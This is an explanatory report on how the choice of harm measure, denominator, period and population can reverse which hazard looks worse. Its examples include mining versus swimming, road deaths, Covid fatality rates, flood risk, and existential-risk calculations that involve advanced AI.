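# How the Choice of Risk Metric and Denominator Changes Which Hazard Looks Worse

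## What goes into a risk figure

A risk metric is the complete rule for turning a hazard into a number: which harm to count, what to divide it by, over what period and for which people. Such rules produce figures like road deaths per year and mining deaths per thousand workers. Two analysts can correctly apply different rules to the same deaths and disagree about which of two hazards is worse. A ranking reversal occurs when, for the same events, hazard A is worse than hazard B on one metric and better on another.

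In 1986, John Morrall, an economist at the US Office of Management and Budget, compared the risks of swimming and mining in *A Review of the Record*, an article in the magazine *Regulation*. He put the average swimmer's risk of dying while swimming at 2.2 in 100,000 a year, and assumed that the average swimmer swims for 10 hours a year and the average miner works for 2,000. On those figures, he wrote, swimming is about 10 times as risky as mining per minute. The same figures make mining about 20 times as risky per year, because the miner spends 200 times as long at work as the swimmer spends in the water (2,000 ÷ 10), at a tenth of the risk per minute (200 ÷ 10 = 20).

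Morrall also listed mining's annual risk, 5.5 in 10,000, and the yearly deaths from each activity, which allows a closer calculation.

| Measure | Swimming | Mining | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 participants per year | 2.2 | 55 | Mining, 25 times |
| Deaths per million hours | 2.2 | 0.275 | Swimming, 8 times |
| Deaths per year in the United States | 2,300 | 600 | Swimming, nearly 4 times |

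So the "about 10" is a rounding of 8, and the true annual ratio is closer to 25 than 20. The order reverses again in the last row because far more people swim than work as miners. Dividing the deaths by the annual risks gives roughly 105 million swimmers and 1.1 million miners.

The 10 hours of swimming a year is Morrall's assumption, not a measurement, and the hourly comparison depends heavily on it. At 80 hours a year, the two activities would be equally risky per hour. The annual comparison does not use the assumption.

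### Harm, denominator, period and population

*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual for chemical plant managers, asks the reader to imagine running an ethylene oxide plant in a small Midwestern town, where a risk assessment has found that the plant's emissions cause 0.007 additional cancers per 3,500 people per year. This figure combines a number of additional cancers, a population size and a period of time.

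The harm, or numerator, is the number of cancers, fatal or not, beyond those that would occur anyway. The denominator is 3,500 people, and the period is a year. The population is those particular people, and it matters a good deal whether they live at the plant gate or across town. Dividing the additional cancers per year by 3,500 gives a risk of 2 in a million per person per year. If the emissions and the risk stayed constant, that would be 140 in a million over 70 years, or one additional cancer in the whole group about every 143 years. A plant manager who wanted to avoid alarm would probably cite the 143-year figure, while an opponent of the plant would cite the 70-year risk.

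Changing the numerator alone can reverse a ranking. In Morrall's tables, the annual risk of smoking is 3.0 in 1,000 with heart disease included and 1.2 in 1,000 for cancer only. The risk of active military duty in the Vietnam era is 2.2 in 1,000. Whether smoking ranks as more dangerous than military duty therefore depends on whether the analyst counts heart disease.

In *Risk*, a guide for a 1989 report of the US National Research Council, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that measuring risk by a single kind of harm favours technologies that do damage in many different ways over those that do a lot of one kind. If only deaths count, a technology that causes few deaths but many injuries looks good. An analyst who wants to include the injuries needs a rate for converting them into deaths, and any rate is open to dispute. When Morrall compared safety regulations, he treated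 50 avoided hospitalisations, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as equal to one avoided death.

The usual denominators are people, hours, kilometres, trips and tonnes of product. Several of these measure exposure, which is the amount of contact with a hazard. Dividing by exposure gives an average that applies to a particular person only if risk rises in proportion to exposure, which it often doesn't. Morrall observed that a pilot who goes hang gliding for 10 hours a year does not face 10 times the risk of a beginner who goes up for an hour, and may even face less risk than the beginner, because practice brings skill. By contrast, he thought that smoking 10 times as many cigarettes probably raises the danger by well over a factor of 10.

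Time periods cause a simpler problem, because people leave them out. The glossary of the US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Air Toxics Assessment* defines a risk of "N in 1 million" as up to N cancers, beyond the normal number, among a million people who all breathe a given concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. The agency warns readers not to compare this with an annual figure unless they first multiply the annual figure by 70. Someone who compared the ethylene oxide plant's 2 in a million per year with another plant's 100 in a million per lifetime would think the second far worse, although the first plant's lifetime risk is 140 in a million. Converting both figures to the same period corrects this error. Swimming and mining present a different problem, because the annual and hourly comparisons are each internally consistent.

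Changing the notation of a risk figure does not change the metric. Covello and colleagues gave the example of a pollutant that kills 1.4 people in 1,000 over a lifetime. A speaker can express that risk as 0.0014, 0.14 percent, or one in 710. Audiences may well react differently to the three, but the order of the hazards doesn't change as long as the speaker uses the same notation for every hazard.

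### Counts, rates and probabilities

A count is the number of events in a stated place and period. Falls killed about 15,000 Americans a year in the 1980s, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Appendix B Tables List*, which accompanies the plant managers' manual. A rate is a count divided by exposure, in this case about 60 deaths per million people per year. A probability is the chance, between 0 and 1, that a specified event happens within a specified period. An American drawn at random had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of dying from a fall in a given year.

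A hospital planner in a city of 100,000 wants the count, which is 6 deaths a year at the national rate. But the count grows with the population even if no one's danger changes, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association noted that rates tend to be steadier over time for this reason. For rare events over short periods, the rate multiplied by the period is so close to the probability that people use "rate" and "probability" interchangeably. The two differ noticeably when events are common or periods are long, because a rate can exceed one per person, which is impossible for a probability.

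Using a group's rate as one person's probability also assumes that the person resembles the group. Morrall put the overall American death rate at about 9 in 1,000 a year, but hardly anyone's own chance of dying in a given year was close to that average. His figures were 0.3 in 1,000 for a five-year-old, about 2 for a 40-year-old, and about 83 for an 80-year-old.

A probability also needs a named event, which may be something other than one person's death. The same appendix reprints figures from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Tornadoes killed 91 people a year and hurricanes 93, and the individual chance of death was 1 in 2.5 million a year for each. Tornadoes and hurricanes that killed 100 or more people were each expected about once in 5 years. A hurricane that killed 1,000 or more was expected once in 25 years, but the probability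 of such a tornado was "very small". Anyone who worries mainly about great disasters therefore has reason to rank hurricanes higher, although the two hazards have nearly equal annual deaths and the same individual risk. Fischhoff noted that an average of past or expected deaths does not distinguish a steady yearly toll from long quiet periods with a rare catastrophe.

### The average person and the person exposed

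By the association's figures, pleasure boating accidents killed about 1,450 Americans a year, or 6 per million of the population. The table does not give the rate per million boaters, which must be higher because most Americans did not go boating. For tornadoes, there are rates for both the whole population and a more exposed group: 0.4 deaths per million people a year across the United States, and 2.2 per million in the tornado-prone Midwest.

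Including unexposed people in the denominator distorts risk figures most for plant emissions. Nearly all the deaths from a toxic release would occur close to the plant, so dividing them by the population of the United States gives a tiny number that understates the risk to people living nearby. Covello and colleagues called the result grossly misleading and compared it to including nonsmokers when calculating the risk of smoking.

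Dividing by only the exposed people suits the neighbours' purposes better, but it still doesn't give a single number, because people are exposed to different degrees. In one sample statement from a later chapter of the manual, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, the risk at the nearest home is 90 percent lower than at the plant gate, and the risk two miles out is 90 percent lower than at the nearest home. The risk at the gate is therefore 100 times the risk two miles out. Driving risks vary by a similar amount. According to the association's notes, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about 100 times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket, and the published figure for "driving" combines the two. The notes also include a warning that, within the same published table, some risks are per person in the whole population and others are per exposed person, often with no explanation.

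### Nine ways to state one hazard

*Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1996) lists nine ways of expressing the risk of death, most of which suit a factory that emits a toxic air pollutant (an "air toxic"). The list extends an earlier one of eight in the plant managers' manual. The right-hand column is this report's explanation of each measure.

| Way of stating the risk | Question that it answers |
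|---|---|
| Deaths per million people in the population | How much does the hazard add to the national death rate? |
| Deaths per million people within x miles of the source | How much danger do the neighbours run? |
| Deaths per unit of concentration | How dangerous is the pollutant at a given level in the air? |
| Deaths per facility | How much harm comes from one plant? |
| Deaths per ton of air toxic released | How many deaths would one ton less from the chimney prevent? |
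| Deaths per ton of air toxic absorbed by people | How harmful is the pollutant once it is in the body? |
| Deaths per ton of chemical produced | What does a ton of the product cost in lives? |
| Deaths per million dollars of product produced | How many deaths go with a given value of output? |
| Loss of life expectancy associated with exposure to the hazard | How much life does exposure take away, on average? |

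The first eight risk figures count deaths but use different denominators. The ninth measures harm differently, giving more weight to a death at 20 than to one at 80.

Suppose a chemical factory's emissions cause deaths in proportion to the amount of pollutant people absorb. If the factory builds a taller chimney, the same emissions spread more thinly and people breathe in less. Deaths per ton released fall, but deaths per ton absorbed stay the same. If the factory then changes its process to halve the emissions from each ton of product, deaths per ton of product halve, while deaths per ton released don't change. If the market price of the chemical then doubles, deaths per million dollars of product halve, even though the risk to people is unchanged.

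Kunreuther and Slovic used the list to argue that choosing a measure takes judgement even when the outcome is as definite as death. According to Fischhoff, some analysts counted annual deaths, others deaths per person exposed or per hour, and others lost life expectancy or lost working days. Their use of the word "risk", he wrote, typically followed the custom of whichever discipline had first taken up the problem. Custom is a poor guide because, as Slovic observed in *The Risk Game*, changing the definition can put a different option at the top of the ranking.

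### Comparisons offered as arguments

People use risk figures to persuade as well as to keep records, so the choices behind the figures matter more. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, described the standard argument that people should accept a technology because its risks are no greater than those of something they already do. He replied that "little follows directly from most comparisons", because people consider the benefits of an activity as well as its risks. It can be sensible to accept a large risk for a large benefit and refuse a small risk that brings none.

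The same view appears in the manual for plant managers, where the classic bad example is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive there. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* puts comparisons between unrelated risks in the lowest of five ranks, and comparisons of the same risk at two dates, or of a risk with a safety standard, in the highest. The ranking is based on practitioners' experience. Sandman, who co-wrote the manual, later conceded that research had not supported all of its conclusions, though he stood by the advice on the worst comparisons.

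Whether the manager's claim is true also depends on the metric. If every cancer is fatal, the ethylene oxide plant's 2 additional cancers per million people per year amount to a 1 in 500,000 chance of death from a year of emissions, or about 1 in 180 million from a day. The Chemical Manufacturers Association equated 300 miles by car with a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a 10-mile drive to the meeting carries a chance of about 1 in 30 million. The drive is therefore about six times as dangerous as a day of emissions, but a year of emissions is 60 times as dangerous as the drive. If the manager compares a year of emissions with a year of road deaths, which the association put at 240 per million people, driving is worse again, by a factor of 120. The manager can honestly cite the first or third comparison, and a resident who makes that drive once but breathes the air all year can honestly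 reply with the second.

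## When a change of denominator reverses a ranking

Suppose hazard A is r times as risky as hazard B on one denominator, with r greater than 1, and an analyst switches to a new denominator, for example from years to hours. Which hazard now looks worse depends on how many new units correspond to each old unit, written k(A) for hazard A and k(B) for hazard B. For a miner who works 2,000 hours a year, k is 2,000.

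A hazard's risk per new unit is its risk per old unit divided by k. The ratio of A's risk to B's therefore becomes:

new ratio = r × k(B) ÷ k(A)

A still looks worse if this ratio is above 1. The order reverses if the ratio is below 1, which happens exactly when:

k(A) ÷ k(B) > r

For Morrall's miners and swimmers, r is 20 per year and the ratio of hours is 200, so the order reverses per hour.

Many pairs of hazards keep their ranking when the denominator changes. Suppose 60 in 100,000 tree surgeons and 10 in 100,000 window cleaners die at work each year, so that r, the ratio of their annual death rates, is 6. If tree surgeons work 1,800 hours a year and window cleaners 600, tree surgeons work only three times as many hours, so their work is still twice as risky per hour. If the hours were swapped, switching to an hourly rate would widen the gap from 6 times to 18 times.

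The test doesn't require death counts. If one job is 20 times as deadly as another per year, and its workers put in at most three times the hours, it is also deadlier per hour. The test also shows how accurate the exposure figures need to be. If r is 20 and the estimated ratio of hours is 200, that estimate could be nearly 10 times too high without changing the order. Converting miles to kilometres can never reverse a ranking, because k is the same for both hazards.

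### One industry at two dates

The same formula applies to trends if A and B are the same activity in an earlier and a later year. The American road deaths in the table below are from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026).

| Measure | 1961 | 1972 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 36,285 | 55,600 | Up 53% |
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 4.92 | 4.41 | Down 10% |
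| Deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles | 47.77 | 46.80 | Down 2% |
| Deaths per 100,000 licensed drivers | 40.89 | 46.95 | Up 15% |

Deaths per mile were 1.12 times as high in 1961 as in 1972, so r is 1.12. If the new denominator is drivers, k is the number of drivers per mile, and k(A) ÷ k(B) equals the factor by which miles per driver grew. The average driver covered about 8,300 miles in 1961 and 10,600 in 1972, a factor of 1.28. Because 1.28 is greater than 1.12, deaths per driver rose even though deaths per mile fell. Miles per vehicle grew by a factor of only 1.09, so deaths per vehicle fell slightly.

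Traffic deaths per person equal deaths per vehicle multiplied by vehicles per person, so roads can become safer per vehicle while becoming more dangerous per person. In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, a study of 88 countries between 1963 and 1999, Kopits and Cropper (2003) found that this happened in most developing countries, because vehicle ownership grew faster than deaths per vehicle fell. Between 1975 and 1998, deaths per person rose by 44 percent in Malaysia but fell by about 60 percent in Canada, where deaths per vehicle fell faster than ownership grew. Kopits and Cropper estimated that deaths per person start to decline at an income of roughly $6,100 to $8,600 a head in 1985 international dollars, depending on how they modelled the trend over time.

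A more recent American reversal was short-lived. According to the US road safety agency NHTSA, road deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 1.34 in 2020 to 1.26 in 2023, while road deaths per 100,000 residents rose from 11.76 to 12.18. Americans had driven much less than usual in 2020. Miles driven per resident then grew by 10 percent, which outweighed the 6 percent fall in deaths per mile. By 2024, both rates were below their 2020 levels.

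### What the condition leaves open

An analyst can use the algebra to tell when a reversal will happen, but not to decide which denominator is right. If both hazards have caused at least one death, there is always some denominator that ranks A above B and another that ranks B above A. To get either ranking, the analyst only has to find a unit that is common enough in one activity and rare enough in the other.

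The right denominator depends on the question, so no further calculation can settle the choice. Deaths per mile fell between 1961 and 1972, which could reassure someone planning a 100-mile drive in 1972. But deaths per driver rose over the same period, and that rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how likely American drivers were to die on the road that year.

The condition also relies on the average rates, which can rank two hazards misleadingly even when the denominator fits the question.

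### Average risk and marginal risk

Dividing crashes by miles gives the average risk per mile. A person deciding whether to drive further needs the marginal risk, which is how much the next mile adds. The two are equal if crashes rise in proportion to miles driven, but often they don't.

Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, argued that accidents per mile make low-mileage groups such as teenagers and the elderly look more dangerous than they are. People who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets with two-way traffic, while people who drive a lot typically cover most of their miles on freeways, where driving is simpler and accidents per mile are far fewer. Beyond a certain mileage, someone who drives half as far as an equally competent driver should therefore have considerably more than half as many accidents.

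Suppose that crashes rise with the square root of annual mileage, and that people who drive 12,000 miles a year average 0.06 crashes. People who drive 3,000 miles then average 0.03, which is half as many crashes per year but twice as many per mile (10 per million miles against 5). This reversal can mislead, because the formula gives both groups the same crash record at equal mileage. If someone in the low-mileage group drove 4,000 miles instead of 3,000, the formula predicts about 0.005 extra crashes a year, about half of what the group's average per-mile rate implies.

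That prediction holds only if the extra miles are like those of people who already drive 4,000. If they are driven on the same city streets as before, each mile may be just as risky. A curve fitted across different drivers describes how those drivers differ, and may not accurately predict what happens when one of them drives more. Janke proposed replacing mileage with "induced exposure", which estimates how much each group drives from accident records, typically by counting the drivers who were not at fault.

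Harm can also rise faster than exposure. A head-on collision requires an oncoming vehicle, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Modeling Intersection Crash Counts and Traffic Volume* (1997) points out that the number of encounters between oncoming vehicles on a stretch of highway grows with the square of the miles driven there. If head-on crashes are proportional to encounters, doubling the traffic quadruples the crashes and doubles the rate per mile driven. Each additional mile then adds twice the average risk, partly because it endangers the drivers coming the other way. A state with twice the traffic on twice the length of highway has only twice as many encounters, so this effect doesn't make larger states more dangerous.

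Many studies of pedestrians and cyclists have found "safety in numbers", in which doubling the traffic less than doubles the accidents. Elvik (2013), in *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist in the same data?*, concluded that this pattern and its opposite, in which accidents more than double, can occur in one data set. A difference in accident rates between a quiet town and a busy one can therefore reflect the amount of traffic as well as how safely people travel.

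### Mixed populations and Simpson's paradox

A comparison can hold in every subgroup but reverse in the total, even when the denominator is the same throughout. This is Simpson's paradox, and early Covid-19 data provide a clear example. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in Italy, as of 9 March 2020, and in China, as of 17 February. Italy had the lower rate in every age group from 10 upwards, but its overall rate was 4.4 percent, against China's 2.3 percent.

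Two of the age groups are enough to reproduce the reversal.

| Age of patient | Italy: deaths among cases | China: deaths among cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 69 | 37 of 1,471 (2.5%) | 309 of 8,583 (3.6%) |
| 80 and over | 202 of 1,532 (13.2%) | 208 of 1,408 (14.8%) |
| Both groups | 239 of 3,003 (8.0%) | 517 of 9,991 (5.2%) |

Italy does better in each row but worse in the total, because 51 percent of its patients in the table were 80 or over, compared with 14 percent of China's. Each country's total is an average of its two rates, weighted by its own mix of patients.

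Standardisation corrects the comparison by giving both countries the same age mix. If China's 9,991 patients had died at Italy's rates for their ages, there would have been about 402 deaths, or 4.0 percent, compared with China's actual 5.2 percent. Applying China's rates to Italy's patients instead gives 9.3 percent, compared with Italy's actual 8.0 percent. Italy has the lower rate both times, and would with any other shared age mix, because its rate is lower in every age group.

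When one population has the lower rate in some groups and the higher rate in others, the choice of weights can decide which ranks worse. Whether this happens may depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. Merging the age groups into under 60 and 60 or over gives Italy a lower rate than China among younger patients (0.1 percent against 0.6) but a higher rate among older ones (7.4 percent against 6.0). The older rate is higher because Italy's older group contains a larger share of people in their seventies and eighties. Standardising to China's age mix adjusts for the share of patients in each band, but not for age differences within a band. With the two broad bands, it gives Italy a rate of 2.4 percent, slightly worse than China's 2.3. With the original ten-year bands, it gives Italy 1.5 percent.

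The standardised figure suits some questions and the total suits others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues estimated that switching from China to Italy raised the fatality rate by 2.2 percentage points in total, but lowered it by 0.8 points if the patients' ages stayed as they were in China. The total reflects everything that differed between the two countries' cases, including who caught the disease and who got tested. The age-adjusted figure is closer to a comparison of how patients of the same age fared. Both estimates depend on an assumed causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and the researchers note that different causal models can fit the same data equally well. Italy also lost its early age-adjusted advantage in mid-March, when the difference changed sign at about the time that hospitals in parts of the country were reportedly overwhelmed.

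Crash rates for partly automated cars have the same problem. If drivers use the system mostly on freeways, its crashes per mile will look low compared with ordinary driving on all roads, even if the system adds no safety. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusts one carmaker's crash rates for road type and driver age to make the comparison fairer.

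### Denominators that are hard to measure

The reversal condition also applies to measurement error if k is the number of true units per recorded unit. For example, the number of confirmed Covid-19 cases depends on whom a country tests. Italy's overall fatality rate per confirmed case was 1.9 times China's. If Italy had more than 1.9 times as many actual infections per confirmed case as China did, its fatality rate per infection would be lower than China's. Few places could count infections directly, but the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* could because almost all its passengers took a test.

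Road statistics have similar weaknesses. Kopits and Cropper used deaths per vehicle instead of deaths per kilometre because they found the distance figures too unreliable, especially in developing countries. Traffic counts at intersections can also contain large errors, because analysts often apply one estimate of daily traffic to several neighbouring intersections along a road.

Errors in a denominator can create a pattern that isn't there. If a survey overestimates how far people cycle in one city, that city will appear to have more cycling and fewer accidents per kilometre, which looks like safety in numbers. Elvik concluded that measuring exposure as a rate or a share, such as kilometres per inhabitant per year, produces this effect as a statistical artefact. He recommended using a count of road users instead.

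It is often unclear which denominator to use for AI incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that reports can increase because each use has become more dangerous, because there is more use, or because people report more of what goes wrong. For self-driving cars, they could divide by the autonomous miles recorded by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. No equivalent record exists for deepfakes, so they added up the stars (user bookmarks) of eight leading deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. That measure misses anyone who makes deepfakes with a commercial app and includes people who bookmarked the code but never ran it. Abraham and colleagues call their exposure measures imperfect and advise readers to concentrate on the broad patterns.

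*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI systems, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. By those indices, incidents per use are falling, even if the number of incidents is growing. Both indices have biases, and if these overstate the growth of usage relative to incidents by more than the measured gap in growth, incidents per use are rising.

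## How risk per occasion adds up over years and lifetimes

Incidents per use and deaths per year measure risk over a single unit of exposure. Most people face a hazard many times, so they may care more about cumulative risk, the probability that an event happens at least once over many occasions or a long period. Of two hazards, the one with the lower risk per occasion can have the higher risk over a lifetime.

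### From one occasion to many

Suppose each occasion carries a probability p of the event, and the occasions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances on any other. The chance of getting through one occasion safely is 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n is (1 − p)ⁿ. In all other cases the event happens at least once:

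cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

People often estimate cumulative risk by multiplying p by n. The product np is the expected number of events, which is larger than the cumulative risk because it counts repeat events as well as the first. With a 1 percent risk per occasion, the two compare as follows.

| Occasions | np | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 30% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |
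| 200 | 200% | 86.6% |

Multiplying the risk per occasion (p) by the number of occasions (n) overstates the cumulative risk by a proportion of about np ÷ 2 when np is small, or about 5 percent when np is 10 percent. For the ethylene oxide plant, multiplying the annual risk of 2 in a million by 70 years gives an error of less than one part in 10,000. For a 1 percent risk per occasion, multiplying gives a cumulative risk of 100 percent after 100 occasions, although there is still a 37 percent chance that nothing happens.

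Some hazards run continuously and don't come in separate occasions. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Cutting a period t into n short slices gives each slice a probability of about λt ÷ n, so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − λt ÷ n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), and therefore:

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−λt)

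A rate of 0.01 a year gives 25.9 percent over 30 years, almost the same as 30 separate years at 1 percent.

### The 100-year flood

According to *Flood Maps*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, places with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year are at high risk and have at least a one-in-four chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. *What are Flood Zones and Maps?*, a page from the federal flood insurance programme's FloodSmart, gives the same figure for high-risk coastal areas.

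A flood of this size is commonly called a "100-year flood", which sounds as if it comes once a century. FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* recommends naming it by its 1 percent annual chance instead. Such floods average one per 100 years, but a given century has a 37 percent chance of none, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

One percent is also the minimum annual chance of flooding for the high-risk zone. A house there with a 3 percent annual chance has a 60 percent chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage. For a house at the zone's edge, "1 percent a year" and "26 percent over 30 years" describe the same risk, even if buyers react to them differently.

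### Where the formula fails

Occasions are not independent when they share a cause of failure. Suppose a hospital uses a new pump on 100 patients, with a 1 percent chance of failure each time. If the failures are independent, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one. Suppose instead the only danger is a design flaw that has a 1 percent chance of existing and would make the pump fail every time. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 percent, however many patients use the pump. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but with the design flaw it comes from a 1 percent chance of 100 failures.

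The formula also fails when an analyst applies an average risk to people whose risks differ. For example, a town might have 1,000 drivers, most of them careful, with an average 1 percent chance of a serious crash each year.

| Drivers | Annual risk of a crash | Expected number who crash at least once in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 900 careful drivers | 0.1% | 27 |
| 100 reckless drivers | 9.1% | 94 |
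| The whole town | 1.0% on average | 121 |
| 1,000 identical drivers, for comparison | 1.0% | 260 |

The formula gives 260 for the average driver, more than twice the true figure, because reckless drivers crash repeatedly, and each repeat raises the town's annual rate without adding to the number of people who have ever crashed. Repeat crashes can also reverse a ranking. If every driver in a second town has a 0.5 percent annual risk, that town has half as many crashes a year as the first, but about 140 of its 1,000 drivers crash at least once in 30 years, compared with 121 in the first town.

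The mixed town also appears to get safer, even though nobody's driving has improved. Among drivers who go the full 30 years without a crash, the average annual risk is 0.16 percent, because few of them are reckless.

Similar arithmetic applies to a single hazard whose rate nobody knows. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 percent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, points out that at that constant rate, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. At 0.01 percent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two 10,000-year survival chances, which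 gives about 18 percent. Averaging the annual rates first gives 0.4 percent.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* recommends "exchangeable" models for extrapolating forecasts. In a typical model of this kind, all periods share an unknown rate, so each quiet period is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose a forecaster gives war a 1 in 6 chance in the first period. If the periods are independent and the chance stays at 1 in 6, the risk of war over ten periods is 84 percent. In a simple exchangeable model, where the chance falls to 1 in 7 after one quiet period, 1 in 8 after two and so on, the ten-period risk is 67 percent.

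A hazard's annual risk can also change over time. In that case, multiplying together each year's chance of safety gives the chance of staying safe for the whole period. Homeownership Matters, a website for American homeowners, reported on a flood model by First Street, a group that studies climate risk. The model estimated that 14.6 million homes had an annual flood risk of 1 percent or more, and projected that another 1.6 million would reach that level by 2050. If a house's annual risk rose steadily from 1 to 2 percent over a 30-year mortgage, its cumulative risk would be 36 percent, compared with 26 percent if the annual risk stayed at 1 percent.

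Finally, a person can die only once, so np no longer gives the expected number of events when the event is death. The formula itself still works if p is the chance of dying on an occasion for someone who is alive to face it, but it doesn't account for people who die of something else first. Suppose a hazard kills at a rate of 1 percent a year and all other causes together at 3 percent. According to the formula, the hazard would kill 26 percent of people over 30 years. In fact, 70 percent of people die of something in that time, and the hazard causes a quarter of those deaths, killing 17 percent of people. If the death rate from other causes fell to 1 percent a year and the hazard's rate stayed the same, the hazard would kill 23 percent.

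### State risks and step risks

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two patterns of risk over time. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows the longer one stays in it. For example, the chance of a large asteroid impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A step risk comes from a single transition. A patient with a weak artery runs a state risk by leaving it alone and a step risk by having an operation to repair it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks" in *The Precipice*.

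Comparing a state risk with a step risk requires a time horizon, and changing the horizon can reverse the ranking. Suppose hazard S carries a constant risk of 1 percent a year, while hazard T carries a total risk of 20 percent, all of it in the next ten years. Each figure below excludes the risk from the other hazard.

| Period | Hazard S | Hazard T | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 10 years | 9.6% | 20% | T |
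| Next 22 years | 19.8% | 20% | Almost equal |
| Next 100 years | 63% | 20% | S |
| Years 11 to 20, if neither has struck | 9.6% | 0% | S |

An analyst who reads T's 20 percent as a rate per decade gets 89 percent over a century and wrongly ranks T above S. Readers can make the same mistake with Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential) this century. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* warned against extrapolating Ord's figure to later centuries, because most of it comes from AI, which the commenter considered a step risk.

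The distinction also affects whether moving faster reduces risk. If humanity could escape hazard S for good after 20 years instead of 40, the cumulative risk would fall from 33 to 18 percent. Making a transition sooner doesn't reduce its step risk, and may raise it by leaving less time to prepare. Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting for advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, this is a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

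Some hazards combine both kinds of risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats superintelligent AI mainly as a transition risk, but accepts that some danger might persist after it arrives safely, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over its competitors.

### This century's risk and humanity's cumulative risk

Confusing the risk in one period with cumulative risk can change the apparent value of safety work by many orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad argued this in the working paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which led to the article *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) in the journal *Ethics*.

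He was criticizing a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one in 100 million is worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad called the claim misleading, though not strictly false. The multiplication works only if the cut gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of surviving the whole billion years, so it has to be a cut in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. For even that small a chance, a constant risk per century could be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many of the people who attach great value to preventing extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, around 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny cut in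 cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous cut in the risk of every century. Thorstad added that people alive today can reduce the risk in their own century but have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

The disagreement is easier to see if the chance of surviving the whole period is written as:

(1 − r) × Q

Here r is this century's risk and Q is the chance of surviving all the later centuries, given that humanity survives this one. Cutting r by d raises the chance of surviving the whole period by d × Q. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives is right for a cut in this century's risk only if Q is close to 1.

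If the risk is 20 percent in every century, Q is effectively zero. Surviving this century would then mean an expected five centuries of life, counting this one, with a billion lives in each. Cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million would therefore save an expected 50 lives.

Thorstad showed how the choice of period changes a cost estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017). They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. Using their highest estimate of that risk, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. Allowing for a 20 percent extinction risk per century from all causes raises the cost to $50, because other catastrophes may kill the people the programme would have saved. If the programme lowers biological risk only in the century when it runs, the cost is $250. Thorstad's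 benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so the programme is more cost-effective than those charities if its effect is permanent, but not if it lasts only a century.

The main reply is that risk need not stay constant. Joe Benton and Dan Keys both made this point in comments on a blog version of the argument (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023). Benton suggested that a few dangerous centuries might be followed by a much longer and safer period. If the risk is 20 percent in each of the first ten centuries and negligible afterwards, Q is 0.8⁹, or 13 percent, and cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million is worth about 13 million lives. Benton divided his own result by 20 to allow for doubt about the model. Doing the same here would still leave about 670,000 lives.

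Keys found it more natural to split the future into two stages. In his example, humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 percent chance of lasting the full billion. Raising the billion-year chance by one in 100 million then means raising the thousand-year chance from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, a modest change that requires no action by people in the distant future.

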